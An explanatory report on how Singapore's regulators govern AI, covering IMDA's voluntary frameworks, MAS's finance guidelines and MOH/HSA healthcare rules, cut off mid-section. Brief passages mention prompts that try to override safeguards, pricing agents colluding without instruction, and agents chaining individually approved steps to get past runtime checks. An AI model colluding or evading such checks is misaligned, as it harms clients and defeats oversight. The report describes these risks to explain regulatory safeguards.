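# IMDA and Singapore's other AI regulators: who covers what in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity

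## Who oversees AI in Singapore, and what is IMDA's part?

Singapore has no general law on artificial intelligence and no single AI regulator. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, publishes voluntary AI frameworks for organisations in every industry. Sector regulators, such as the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) in finance and the Ministry of Health (MOH) in healthcare, write their own AI guidance and have existing statutory powers to license and supervise firms. A bank that launches a chatbot therefore answers to MAS as a bank and to the data protection commission for its customers' personal data. No regulator directly holds the bank to IMDA's advice on chatbots.

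Officials and lawyers call guidance for every industry "horizontal". Most of Singapore's horizontal guidance on AI comes from IMDA.

### IMDA and the data protection commission

IMDA is a statutory board under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). An Act of Parliament created it and sets out its powers. It regulates telecoms and media, where it licenses operators and broadcasters and can penalise those that break the terms. It also promotes the digital economy. The law firm Drew & Napier describes both roles in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal survey, saying that IMDA regulates the two industries and drives the country's digital transformation. The AI frameworks belong mostly to the second role. IMDA cannot revoke a bank's or hospital's licence, and its guidance to them is advisory.

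The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which is part of IMDA, enforces the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) of 2012 across industries. The Act governs how private organisations collect, use and disclose personal data. The PDPC can investigate and fine organisations that break it, whether or not AI is involved.

In March 2024 the PDPC published advisory guidelines on personal data in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. They cover when a company may train a model on personal data without fresh consent (the Act has exceptions for business improvement and for research), what it should tell people once the system is running, and what an outside vendor is responsible for when it builds the system. The PDPC uses the guidelines to explain how it interprets existing duties under the Act, not to add new ones, so a company that departs from them takes a bigger risk than one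 that ignores ordinary advice. In July 2026 the PDPC added guidelines on personal data and generative AI. GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?* described these as advisory too, though the PDPC strongly encourages organisations to adopt them.

### The frameworks and the tests

IMDA's main documents are its three Model AI Governance Frameworks. The oldest dates from January 2019, with a second edition in 2020, and covers what officials now call traditional AI, which predicts or classifies from past data. According to *Governing AI* (2025), an official account in the Civil Service College's journal, ETHOS, this framework has two principles. Decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be "human-centric", meaning technically safe or under enough human control to make them safe.

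Under the framework, an organisation assigns responsibility for AI internally, decides how much human involvement each kind of decision needs, manages data and models carefully, and communicates with the people affected. To set the level of human involvement, it weighs how likely harm is and how severe it would be, then chooses whether a person must approve each decision, supervise and step in when needed, or stay out of it. A companion guide turns the framework into self-assessment questions.

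The generative AI framework followed in May 2024. It has nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (showing where content came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. A single company can act on some of these, such as testing and incident reporting, but others are jobs for governments or the industry as a whole. According to Chambers, the framework sets out actions for policymakers as well as industry. This makes it harder to use as a checklist than the 2020 edition.

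The newest framework deals with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with limited human involvement. An agent might update a customer database or make a payment. The minister, Josephine Teo, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) stressed that humans remain ultimately accountable. The current text, version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), came out in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA recommends that an organisation do the following:

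- Limit the risks before building anything. The organisation looks at how bad an error would be (can the agent change data or only read it, and can anyone undo what it does?) and at how likely one is, given the agent's freedom, the complexity of the task and its exposure to untrusted outside data. It then restricts the agent's tools and permissions to match.
- Keep people accountable. Staff and outside vendors each have defined responsibilities, and a human approves high-stakes or irreversible steps. People tend to wave through a system that has usually been right, so IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond.
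- Test and monitor. Before release, testers check whether the agent completes tasks correctly, obeys policy and uses its tools properly. After that the organisation rolls it out gradually and keeps watching.
- Inform and train users. They should know what the agent can do and which data it can reach, and staff should keep enough skill to do critical work by hand if the agent fails.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. By the company's account, its agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent is not allowed to handle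 the last 10%, which includes security changes.

AI Verify, which IMDA released in May 2022, is a testing framework and software toolkit for checking AI systems against 11 governance principles. It combines technical tests of the system with process checks on the organisation. IMDA has mapped it to the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, so that companies can reuse some of the same work abroad. In May 2025, IMDA extended the framework to cover the risks of generative AI. IMDA's subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, brings in outside developers and runs Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing large language models. The ETHOS account describes AI Verify as "by no means a perfect tool".

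More practical help came in January 2026 with IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). (An LLM is a large language model, and the kit is for the applications that companies build on top of one.) It expands on the "testing and assurance" dimension of the generative AI framework and supports AI Verify's process checks. The developer works through it before release:

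1. Decide which of five risks apply: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leakage of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts that try to override the safeguards. Set a passing mark for each.
2. Test the application's outputs as a user would see them, then its components, such as input filters, to find out where a failure comes from.
3. Compare the results with the passing marks and decide what to fix.

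IMDA sets no universal passing mark because, it reasons, a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a customer enquiry bot. That seems right for testing, but it also means two companies can both say they passed the starter kit's tests even if their tools have quite different levels of safety.

In July 2026 IMDA issued its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, which centre on a "chatbot info card" for users that Teo likened to a medicine label. According to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026), the card should explain in plain language a chatbot's capabilities and limits, its safety practices, its use of data, and how to report a concern. The guidelines are voluntary, but Tabla reported that Google, Meta, DBS Bank and others would introduce cards within 12 months.

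### Four degrees of legal force

Singapore's AI documents differ a good deal in what can happen to someone who ignores them.

- Voluntary guidance carries no penalty of its own. The agentic AI framework is an example. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* adds the necessary caution that organisations stay legally accountable for what their agents do.
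- A supervisory expectation is a standard that a regulator uses to judge a firm under its supervision, without its being a rule of law. MAS's AI risk management guidelines of October 2026 work this way. Under them, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported, a financial institution answers even for AI that someone else built or runs.
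- A licence condition binds the holder as a term of its permission to operate. The clearest example in IMDA's own field is older than today's AI and not about it: internet content providers operate under a class licence that obliges them to follow IMDA's Internet Code of Practice.
- A statute binds everyone within its scope. The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 bans online election advertising that shows realistic but fake representations of candidates. Chambers identifies it as the first Singapore legislation to contain the words "artificial intelligence".

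Voluntary guidance can still count when a regulator or a court judges conduct, because many binding rules are open-ended. The PDPA, for example, requires "reasonable" security arrangements for personal data. If a company's chatbot gave out customer records, the company would have to argue that its precautions were reasonable, and a free government test kit with a chapter on data leakage would be an obvious benchmark. A negligence claim would raise much the same question. This is an inference from how such standards work, and Singapore has little case law to test it. According to Chambers, enforcement so far has concerned lawyers and litigants who submitted unchecked AI output to the courts.

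In August 2026 Cai Yinzhou, a member of Parliament, asked what standard of care applies to organisations whose AI agents act without human review. MDDI (2026) replied by describing the agentic framework, which calls for clear oversight roles, meaningful human accountability, and controls in proportion to risk. MDDI did not call the framework the legal standard, but a lawyer on either side of a dispute would quote it.

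Firms also have a much stronger reason to follow guidance when their sector's regulator adopts the same ideas. The ETHOS account calls MAS's fairness and ethics principles and MOH's AI guidelines "closely aligned" with IMDA's Model Framework.

### Who covers what

| Body | Sector | Main AI document or law | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Telecoms and media; AI guidance for all industries | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | January 2026, revised May 2026 | Voluntary |
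| PDPC (part of IMDA) | Personal data in private organisations | Advisory guidelines on AI recommendation and decision systems | March 2024 | Advisory, on a binding statute (PDPA) |
| MAS | Finance | Guidelines on AI Risk Management | October 2026 | Supervisory expectation |
| MOH | Healthcare providers | AI in Healthcare Guidelines (AIHGle 2.0), with HSA | March 2026 | Good-practice guidance |
| Health Sciences Authority (HSA) | Medical devices | Health Products Act, which requires registration of devices that use machine learning | 2007 | Statute |
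| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) | Cybersecurity, all industries | Guidelines on Securing AI Systems | October 2024; addendum on agents June 2026 | Voluntary |
| Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS, also CCS) | Competition and consumer protection | Competition Act, not specific to AI | 2004 | Statute |
| Ministry of Law | Legal services | Guide for Using Generative AI in the Legal Sector | March 2026 | Guidance |

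The competition commission's role in AI mainly concerns pricing. In the agentic framework, to which the commission contributed, IMDA warns that pricing agents at rival firms could monitor each other and settle on higher prices without being told to collude. Competition law is built around agreements between firms, so a price rise that no human agreed to would be a difficult case for the commission.

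The Ministry of Law launched its guide for lawyers who use generative AI on 6 March 2026. It sets out the ministry's expectations on professional ethics, confidentiality and transparency. Since October 2024, the courts have also had a guide, which allows lawyers and people representing themselves to use generative AI to prepare court documents. Judges have reprimanded some who did not check the output and ordered some to pay costs personally.

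### The argument over a general AI law

The ETHOS account gives three official reasons for not having a general AI law: the technology moves too fast for one set of rules, nobody can foresee every risk, and a law passed too early may be neither practical nor enforceable. In February 2026, MDDI similarly said it was not imposing technical requirements because testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. The starter kit offers some support for this view. The agency that wrote its tests lets each company set the passing mark, so it would be hard to make those tests compulsory.

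The government also says much of the necessary law already exists. MDDI (2026) set this out on 7 July in reply to Alex Yeo, a member of Parliament who had asked what would lead the government to regulate a high-risk use of AI. The ministry considers how people deploy the technology, what harm may follow, and whether existing measures deal with it. Employers who use AI tools must still meet fair-employment requirements, and the police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-enabled scams. Parliament passed a specific law on election advertising, where the government had found a gap. The ministry added that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset", but they give agencies feedback for later policy.

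Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, describe Singapore's whole approach to AI as voluntary or "quasi" regulation, with a growing emphasis on standards and audit-like frameworks. Singapore's government is willing to intervene and can legislate faster than most, which they think other countries should bear in mind before copying the model. A company has more reason to follow voluntary guidance if it believes a binding rule could arrive quickly. Allen and colleagues also point out that people harmed by AI can sue under the general law. Claimants would have to rely on contract, negligence and sale-of-goods rules, because Singapore has no product liability statute.

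MDDI (2025) argued in October 2025 that other laws and guidelines make up for the weak enforcement powers in Singapore's AI rules. It cited the PDPA, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act, together with guidelines in healthcare, finance and law. The argument is good where a statute targets the harm in question or a regulator already supervises the firm. It is weaker in other cases. Some of the items cited are guidelines, which are binding only to the extent that another power backs them.

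Yeo exposed one such place when he also asked whether the government would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as decisions about jobs. The ministry pointed to fair-employment law, whose ban on discrimination covers biased results but does not require a person to review a job application.

Other members have asked when voluntary guidance would become binding. In May 2026, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger enforceable standards on agents for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no trigger but promised to keep monitoring with the sector regulators. In September, Cassandra Lee asked about compulsory disclosure for sensitive uses of AI, such as those involving health or children. MDDI (2026) called the chatbot guidelines a "voluntary baseline" and repeated the considerations from July. Those considerations are sensible, but a company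 could not tell from them whether its own product is close to being subject to binding rules.

The government's tone has since shifted somewhat. In September, Teo said that AI may eventually need layers of safeguards and standards like those of civil aviation (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). In October, she said that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. On 4 November, her colleague Jasmin Lau told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners to develop safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, 2026, *Who answers for AI agents?*). If binding rules come, the precedent of the election law suggests that they will be narrow rules for particular uses, probably with an existing regulator in charge.

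## How does the Monetary Authority supervise AI in finance?

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and supervises its banks, insurers, fund managers and payment firms. It started with a short list of AI principles in 2018, then worked with the industry to turn them into tests. In October 2026 it issued guidelines on AI risk for every financial institution, and the first of these apply from October 2027.

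### The FEAT principles

MAS published its principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) in November 2018. That was two months before IMDA's first Model Framework, according to *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas* by Li (2021), a MAS official. Finance therefore had its own AI guidance before Singapore had any that covered all industries.

The Monetary Authority's 14 principles cover decisions that firms make with "artificial intelligence and data analytics", a phrase broad enough to include an ordinary statistical credit score. FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from an international programme on access to finance, reprints the principles in full.

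- Fairness (four principles). A firm should not systematically disadvantage any person or group through these decisions unless it can justify them. It should also be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs, and should regularly check its data, models and decisions for accuracy and unintended bias.
- Ethics (two). A firm holds decisions made with AI to at least the same ethical standards as decisions made by people, and keeps its use of AI in line with its own codes of conduct.
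- Accountability (five). A firm answers for the models it buys as well as those it builds. Someone with the right authority approves their use, and the board knows about it. Customers can appeal against a decision, and the reviewer considers any relevant, verified information they add.
- Transparency (three). A firm tells customers in its general communications that it uses AI. If a customer asks, it explains which data it used, how the data affected the decision, and what the consequences may be.

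The exception "unless these decisions can be justified" matters because lenders have to treat applicants differently. Some are more likely to default, so a ban on unequal outcomes would make lending impossible. But the principles do not define how to measure a disadvantage, or how large one must be before a firm has to justify it, so banks needed a method for determining both.

### Veritas: turning the principles into tests

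The government announced Veritas at the 2019 Singapore FinTech Festival as part of its national AI strategy. MAS convened a consortium of more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms to work out how to apply FEAT. According to Gradient Institute's *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, the core members in the first phase were the institute, Element AI, the insurer IAG's Firemark Labs, the consultancy EY, and the banks HSBC and UOB.

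That phase, in 2020, covered only fairness and two uses of AI in banking. UOB and Element AI worked on credit risk scoring, while HSBC, Firemark Labs and Gradient Institute worked on customer marketing, according to Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of fairness metrics*. The second phase added the other FEAT principles and insurance cases on underwriting and fraud detection. In February 2022 the consortium, which by then had 27 members, released five white papers and an open-source toolkit. The papers include a FEAT checklist for firms to use while developing a system, according to the MAS announcement in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies* (2022).

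The fairness assessment has five parts, which Li sets out in this order:

1. Describe the system's objectives and context.
2. Examine the data and models for unintended bias.
3. Measure disadvantage.
4. Justify the use of personal attributes.
5. Examine how the firm monitors the system.

The method separates the people who develop a system from those who deploy it and those who assess it. The assessors choose their fairness measures before they complete the analysis and must justify the choice. This makes it harder to try several measures and report the most flattering one. The assessors then respond to feedback from inside the firm and write a self-assessment report, which can contribute to external reporting.

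Swiss Re, a reinsurer, describes a hypothetical insurer that uses AI to decide which applicants can have simplified underwriting, a shorter route to a policy. The insurer compares false negative rates by gender and ethnicity. Each group's rate is the share of its qualifying applicants to whom the system does not offer the shorter route. The insurer aims for the rates to differ by no more than 20%.

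Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system wrongly passes over 10% of qualified men and 13% of qualified women. The women's rate is 1.3 times the men's, so the system misses the objective. The insurer must then look for the cause in its data or model and either fix the system or justify the difference.

The 20% limit comes from the "four-fifths rule", which US agencies use to look for discrimination in hiring. It is less suitable for error rates. Rates of 1% and 1.3% would fail the test, although the higher rate affects only three more people in every thousand, while rates of 40% and 47% would pass despite a difference of 70. A firm that looked only at the ratio could focus on the wrong system.

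HSBC's study of loans to foreign nationals shows why the fourth part of the assessment allows the use of personal attributes if it can be justified. The system would have rejected more foreign nationals if it had ignored nationality, according to CNPLaw's *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* (2021). One plausible reason is that newcomers have short local credit histories, which a model without nationality data may treat as a sign of risk. The law firm says using nationality was justifiable because it helped the system meet the objectives set in the first part of the assessment. It adds that a lender that finds bias in its historical data early can also adjust the threshold for foreign nationals.

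In both cases the firm chooses its own definition of fairness, and definitions can conflict. If two groups default at different rates, a lender with the same error rates for both will usually approve them at different rates. Veritas requires the lender to document and defend its definition, which is useful to a supervisor, but two banks can pass the same assessment with different definitions.

In February 2022, MAS was working with IMDA and the PDPC to include the Veritas toolkit in the PDPC's AI testing framework, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI*. IMDA released its testing tool, AI Verify, three months later.

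### The 2024 review and Project MindForge

FEAT and Veritas mostly concern how one system treats the people it makes decisions about. A large bank also needs to know how many AI systems it has, who is responsible for each, and which could do serious damage if they failed. In 2024 MAS reviewed how banks were managing AI model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. MAS proposed to apply the draft guidelines, which built on this review, to all financial institutions (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, 2025).

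MAS launched Project MindForge in mid-2023 to improve how financial institutions manage AI risk. On 20 March 2026, it published the project's AI risk management toolkit, which was developed by a consortium of 24 firms, including banks, insurers and capital market firms. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* explains that the central document is an operationalisation handbook, which is accompanied by case studies. There is also an executive handbook for firms with different amounts of AI experience, which Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* describes as a companion to the proposed guidelines.

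The toolkit came out more than six months before the final guidelines. This let firms start preparing and let MAS see whether practitioners could turn its draft into procedures. But a method written by 24 firms may suit companies with specialist risk teams better than a small fund manager or payment company.

### What the 2026 guidelines expect

MAS issued the final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. Each institution decides how best to meet the expectations given the nature and scale of its AI use, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*. They take effect in two stages, whose contents Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* summarises:

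| Part of the guidelines | Subject | Date to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 3 and 4 | Oversight of AI risk; risk management systems, policies and procedures | From 7 October 2027 |
| Sections 5 and 6 | Controls over the AI life cycle; capability and capacity | By 7 October 2028 |

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* outlines the November 2025 draft, which covers the same four areas and shows in more detail what MAS intended for each.

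Under the final guidelines, a firm's board and senior management oversee AI risk, with clear accountability for it. They set the firm's risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to take) and its frameworks, policies and procedures. In the draft, MAS also proposed that a firm with material overall exposure to AI risk should have a dedicated committee drawn from different functions, such as the technology staff who understand a model and the compliance staff who know the rules on selling to customers.

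**AI inventory.** MAS proposed that each firm define what it counts as AI, look for it in all relevant parts of the business, and keep an accurate, up-to-date inventory of its use. Systems that a firm built itself are probably easier to identify than AI features that suppliers add to software the firm already has, or public chatbots that employees may use without telling anyone.

The firm then rates its AI uses in a **risk materiality assessment**. The draft's three dimensions were impact, complexity and reliance. A tool that summarises meeting notes for staff might use a very complex model, but an error would usually do little harm and a reader could correct it. A simpler model that rejects loan applications without human review would score higher on impact and reliance. According to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, the ratings determine which uses need stricter controls. Two firms could reasonably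 rate the same product differently if only one has staff check its output.

**Life cycle controls.** MAS expects firms to identify, assess and manage AI risks throughout a system's life. The draft's controls included data management, fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management. The bias and explanation issues covered by FEAT became part of ordinary risk management, alongside questions such as who may approve a new version of a model. Firms have until October 2028 to put these controls in place, probably because they need the inventory and ratings before they can decide which controls each system needs.

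**Third-party AI.** A firm is accountable for the AI in the services it delivers, even if another company developed or operates it. FEAT said the same about externally sourced models in 2018, but this matters more now that many firms build on a few large general-purpose models. A bank can test how these models perform on its own tasks, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or stop the supplier from retiring a version. Bird & Bird list concentration and dependency among the risks behind the draft. If many banks rely on one supplier, a single failure could affect them all, and no bank can remove that risk through its own controls.

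Failing to meet the guidelines is not an offence and does not carry a fine. MAS sets binding requirements in separate instruments called notices. But how well a firm follows guidelines can affect MAS's assessment of the firm's risk, and a worse assessment can lead to closer supervision. If a failure also breaches a notice, a licence condition or a statute, MAS can use its powers under those. Some summaries make the guidelines sound stricter. Digital Policy Alert calls the expectations "requirements", and Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* says firms "must adopt" the draft's controls. Linklaters was probably right about the practical effect, though. It found the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but expected many firms to need major compliance work.

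### What the industry objected to

The consultation ran from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asia's securities industry, strongly supported MAS's aim of promoting responsible AI use. Its main objections were that the scope was too broad, that firms might have to apply too much governance to low-impact tools, and that the proposals overlapped with MAS's existing guidelines on technology risk. The US-based Investment Company Institute also responded on behalf of fund managers.

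MAS kept the overall scope, which covers all financial institutions and all AI. It addresses the worry about low-impact tools mainly through proportionality. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists applying the guidelines "in a risk-proportionate manner" among the four key expectations, and MAS said that respondents strongly supported this approach. Proportionality should help with the cost of controls, but it helps less with the cost of finding and rating tools, since a firm has to identify a tool and consider its risks before it can decide that the tool needs few controls.

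The clearest change in the final version is that firms get 24 months, instead of the 12 MAS had proposed, to meet the requirements on life cycle controls and capability. The transition period for oversight and risk management systems is still 12 months.

### How MAS relates its guidance to IMDA's

In its consultation, MAS said the new guidelines "complement" the FEAT principles, IMDA's Model Framework and the work of the AI Verify Foundation. So the guidelines do not replace FEAT, and a bank that has already used IMDA's material can build on that work. For instance, it could use results from IMDA's starter kit as evidence that it tested a chatbot, then add what MAS expects, such as an inventory entry and a risk rating.

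The word leaves open what a bank should do if the documents differ on a detail. The bank will almost certainly follow MAS, whose supervisors examine it and whose opinion affects its business. IMDA's advice is likely to matter most where MAS has said less, and AI agents are the main current example. IMDA also made specific comments on agents in its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a reply to a consultation on good practice for AI in finance by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally.

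### AI agents in finance

The October guidelines cover all kinds of AI, including agents, but MAS has treated agents as needing further work. In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial firms set out a framework in a white paper, "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime" (SAFR). Lim (2026), in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, reported that the framework came from BuildFin.ai, a MAS programme that supports responsible AI in the sector and continues the MindForge collaboration.

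"Runtime" means while the software is operating. Under SAFR, an agent proposes an action, and a safeguard checks and records the proposal before anything happens. For example, if a wealth management agent proposes to sell a client's bonds and buy shares, the bank's system could check whether the client's instructions allow the trade and whether it is small enough to go ahead without a human. The system could then let the trade through, block it or send it to an adviser. Testing before release cannot cover every situation an agent will meet, so it is sensible to add a check on each action. The record would also help the bank or MAS find out later what went wrong.

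This works best for actions with clear limits, such as payments and trades. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) noted that financial firms often use agents to review documents, write structured assessments and produce personalised insights for customers. It is much harder to check automatically whether an assessment is misleading than whether a payment is over a limit. An agent could also take steps that each pass the check but together do something the client never wanted, unless the safeguard checks the whole sequence.

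MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what additional guidance on agents would be useful. One difficult question will be how to handle agents that customers bring themselves. On 19 November 2026 MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to give AI agents their financial account login details, because there were not enough safeguards to ensure that agents act safely and follow instructions (AsiaOne, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*, 2026). The October guidelines are addressed to financial institutions, and the company behind a consumer's agent may not be one. If the agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank may not be able to tell that it is dealing with software.

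## Who is responsible for AI in healthcare?

Two authorities are responsible for AI in healthcare. The Ministry of Health (MOH) licenses hospitals, clinics and other providers under the Healthcare Services Act 2020, and the Health Sciences Authority (HSA) regulates medical devices, including software, under the Health Products Act 2007. If a hospital uses AI to look for cancer in chest X-rays, the supplier must register the software with HSA, and the hospital answers to MOH for the care it provides.

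MOH and HSA also publish joint guidelines on AI, which they revised on 10 March 2026. The current edition, AIHGle 2.0 (pronounced "agile"), covers medical devices and a good deal of hospital software that HSA does not regulate.

### What counts as a medical device

The Health Sciences Authority (HSA) decides whether software is a medical device based on its intended purpose. According to HSA's *Digital Health*, a product is generally a medical device if it is meant for a medical purpose, such as detecting, diagnosing, monitoring or treating a condition. Two products that run on the same AI model could therefore be classified differently.

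Suppliers of standalone software have had a fast route to registration since 2018. If regulators in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan or the United States have already approved a product, the supplier can start selling it once it has successfully submitted its application, and HSA reviews the product in the background. This probably helps foreign companies more than local start-ups that have not sought approval abroad. HSA also advises developers while they are working on a product, and digital health products account for over 40% of these consultations.

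The Health Sciences Authority (HSA) stays involved after a device is registered, because software keeps changing. Its *Regulatory Guidelines for Software Medical Devices* (2022) recommend that manufacturers manage risk throughout a product's life, including when they update it. HSA also monitors how devices perform in real use.

### From the 2021 guidelines to AIHGle 2.0

MOH and HSA wrote the first AIHGle in 2021 with Synapxe, the public health technology agency then called Integrated Health Information Systems. It mainly covered AI medical devices and secondarily other AI in healthcare, according to the OECD, and one of its aims was to point developers to HSA's registration requirements. MOH's *AI-based Diagnostic Solutions* (2023), a reply to a member of Parliament, described AIHGle as good practice for developers and "implementers". By then, hospitals were using AI for several purposes,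 including diagnosing diabetic eye disease.

That left a lot of other software with little specific guidance. Researchers at Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore, reviewed the rules in developed countries and found five broad gaps, particularly for AI that is not a medical device. According to Duke-NUS's *Digital Health*, they then held two roundtables with MOH in April and August 2024, where doctors, lawyers, companies and patient advocates discussed issues such as clinical validation and legal liability.

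The 2026 revision focuses more on AI outside the device rules. It also separates the responsibilities of developers, deployers (healthcare organisations) and users (healthcare professionals), and adds guidance on transparency and assessing risks before deployment. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MOH and HSA launch refreshed AI in Healthcare Guidelines* (2026) notes that the guidelines apply to all AI but concentrate on machine learning, because it is complex, hard to inspect and easy to use on a large scale. New sections cover generative AI and apps that companies offer directly to consumers. The Ministry of Health's *Emerging regulatory policy issues* calls AIHGle a "living document", so further revisions are likely.

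### Three categories of use

AIHGle 2.0 sorts AI by its role in patient care. The guidelines cover the first two categories below, and MOH and HSA refer organisations to IMDA's Model Frameworks for the third.

| Category | What the AI does | Examples | Main guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Supports a clinical decision and directly affects a patient's care | Marking suspicious areas on a chest X-ray; helping pharmacists decide which patients need more attention | AIHGle 2.0, plus HSA's rules if it is a device |
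| Clinical-Ops | Forms part of clinical work without directly affecting a clinical decision | Transcribing a consultation; giving patients standard information about their medicines | AIHGle 2.0 |
| Ops | Helps to run the organisation | Scheduling appointments; managing inventory | IMDA's Model Frameworks |

This division of responsibility is unusually explicit. MAS's guidelines cover even a bank's meeting-room booking tool, while MOH and HSA leave such tools to IMDA. A hospital can therefore reserve clinical review for systems that could harm a patient, but it first has to classify its systems correctly.

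AI uses can be hard to classify. Software that forecasts how many beds a hospital will need next week is an Ops use, even if it draws on medical records. Scott Wong, a doctor writing in the magazine of the Singapore Medical Association (2026), describes models that use patients' diagnoses, vital signs and medications to predict how long they will stay in hospital. If managers use the predictions to plan staffing, no patient's treatment depends directly on them, but if a doctor used them to choose whom to send home, the use would probably be Clinical.

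### What developers, deployers and users should do

AIHGle 2.0 has seven principles: safety, fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness, security and data protection, and alignment with human values or goals. MOH and HSA explain how these apply to each group and recommend that the parties formally document who is responsible for what.

- Developers design and test the system, and check whether it is a medical device. They should also give the hospital the information it needs to judge the product. Wong's examples include the datasets behind it and how the developer tested it.
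- Deployers keep a registry of their AI systems and test each one before using it on patients. Afterwards they monitor its performance and keep a process for reporting incidents. People from several disciplines should take part in governing it, since a problem that an engineer would miss may be obvious to a nurse.
- Users remain responsible for their professional judgement. A doctor who accepts an AI system's suggestion has still made the decision.

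Wong's project shows why a hospital should not rely entirely on the developer's tests. During the COVID-19 pandemic he built a tool to read photographs of home test kits, because he was classifying thousands of them a day by hand. He trained it on thousands of images he had made himself, and testing it on those images would not have revealed that patients' photographs were very different. Some people put the kit on an instruction sheet that had a drawing of a positive result, and others sent selfies with their identity card and a clock. Migrant workers often had poor cameras and dim dormitory lighting. The tool was most accurate when Wong asked patients to crop the picture to an upright rectangle around the kit.

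Explainability is harder to achieve with modern AI. In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) argue that it should not always be a condition for using a tool. Doctors prescribe some medicines without fully understanding how they work. For an opaque AI tool, the ethicists suggest asking whether its use is justifiable, which depends on whether it leads to good outcomes and whether the doctor can defend relying on it in light of what the patient wants. Good average outcomes would do little to help a patient find out why the system missed her tumour. The ethicists accept that explanations also help people to audit a system, find errors and establish legal responsibility.

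### When a guideline says "mandatory"

In AIHGle 2.0, MOH and HSA call human oversight mandatory for Clinical and Clinical-Ops uses. But Baker McKenzie describes the document as recommended best practice, so, like IMDA's frameworks, it carries no penalty of its own. "Mandatory" here is best understood as the minimum the authorities expect of a responsible provider.

Some of the duties around it do have statutory force:

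| Duty | Who has it | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a manufacturer's licence | Device manufacturer | Health Products Act, section 12(1) |
| Register a device | Device supplier | Health Products Act, section 15(1) |
| Report adverse effects of a device | Companies and providers within HSA's rules | Health Products Act, with fines and possible imprisonment |
| Protect personal data | Organisations under the PDPA | PDPA |
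| Keep a registry, test and monitor AI systems | Deployer | AIHGle 2.0; further duties if the system is a device |
| Keep a human in oversight | Deployer and user | AIHGle 2.0, with indirect support from licensing and professional codes |

The indirect support in the last row matters because MOH can act against a provider that breaks the Healthcare Services Act or its licence conditions, and doctors, nurses and pharmacists have binding codes of conduct. If a clinic let software prescribe without supervision and a patient came to harm, MOH could ask whether the clinic had provided proper care, and the doctor might have to answer to the Singapore Medical Council. Neither body would need a rule specifically about AI. But it would be difficult to penalise a clinic merely for having no AI registry.

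Human oversight can also differ considerably within the Clinical-Ops category. When AI drafts a case note, the doctor can read the draft before saving it. But the category also includes software that counsels patients about their medication, and a patient may hear a mistake before any professional does. A pharmacist could approve the content in advance and review a sample of conversations, but this is weaker than checking every answer.

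### A transcription tool that begins to diagnose

Suppose a clinic buys software that records and transcribes consultations, then summarises them for the doctor to check. This is a Clinical-Ops use and the software is not a medical device, so HSA does not need to register it. Public hospitals already have such a tool, Note Buddy, which works in Singapore's four main languages.

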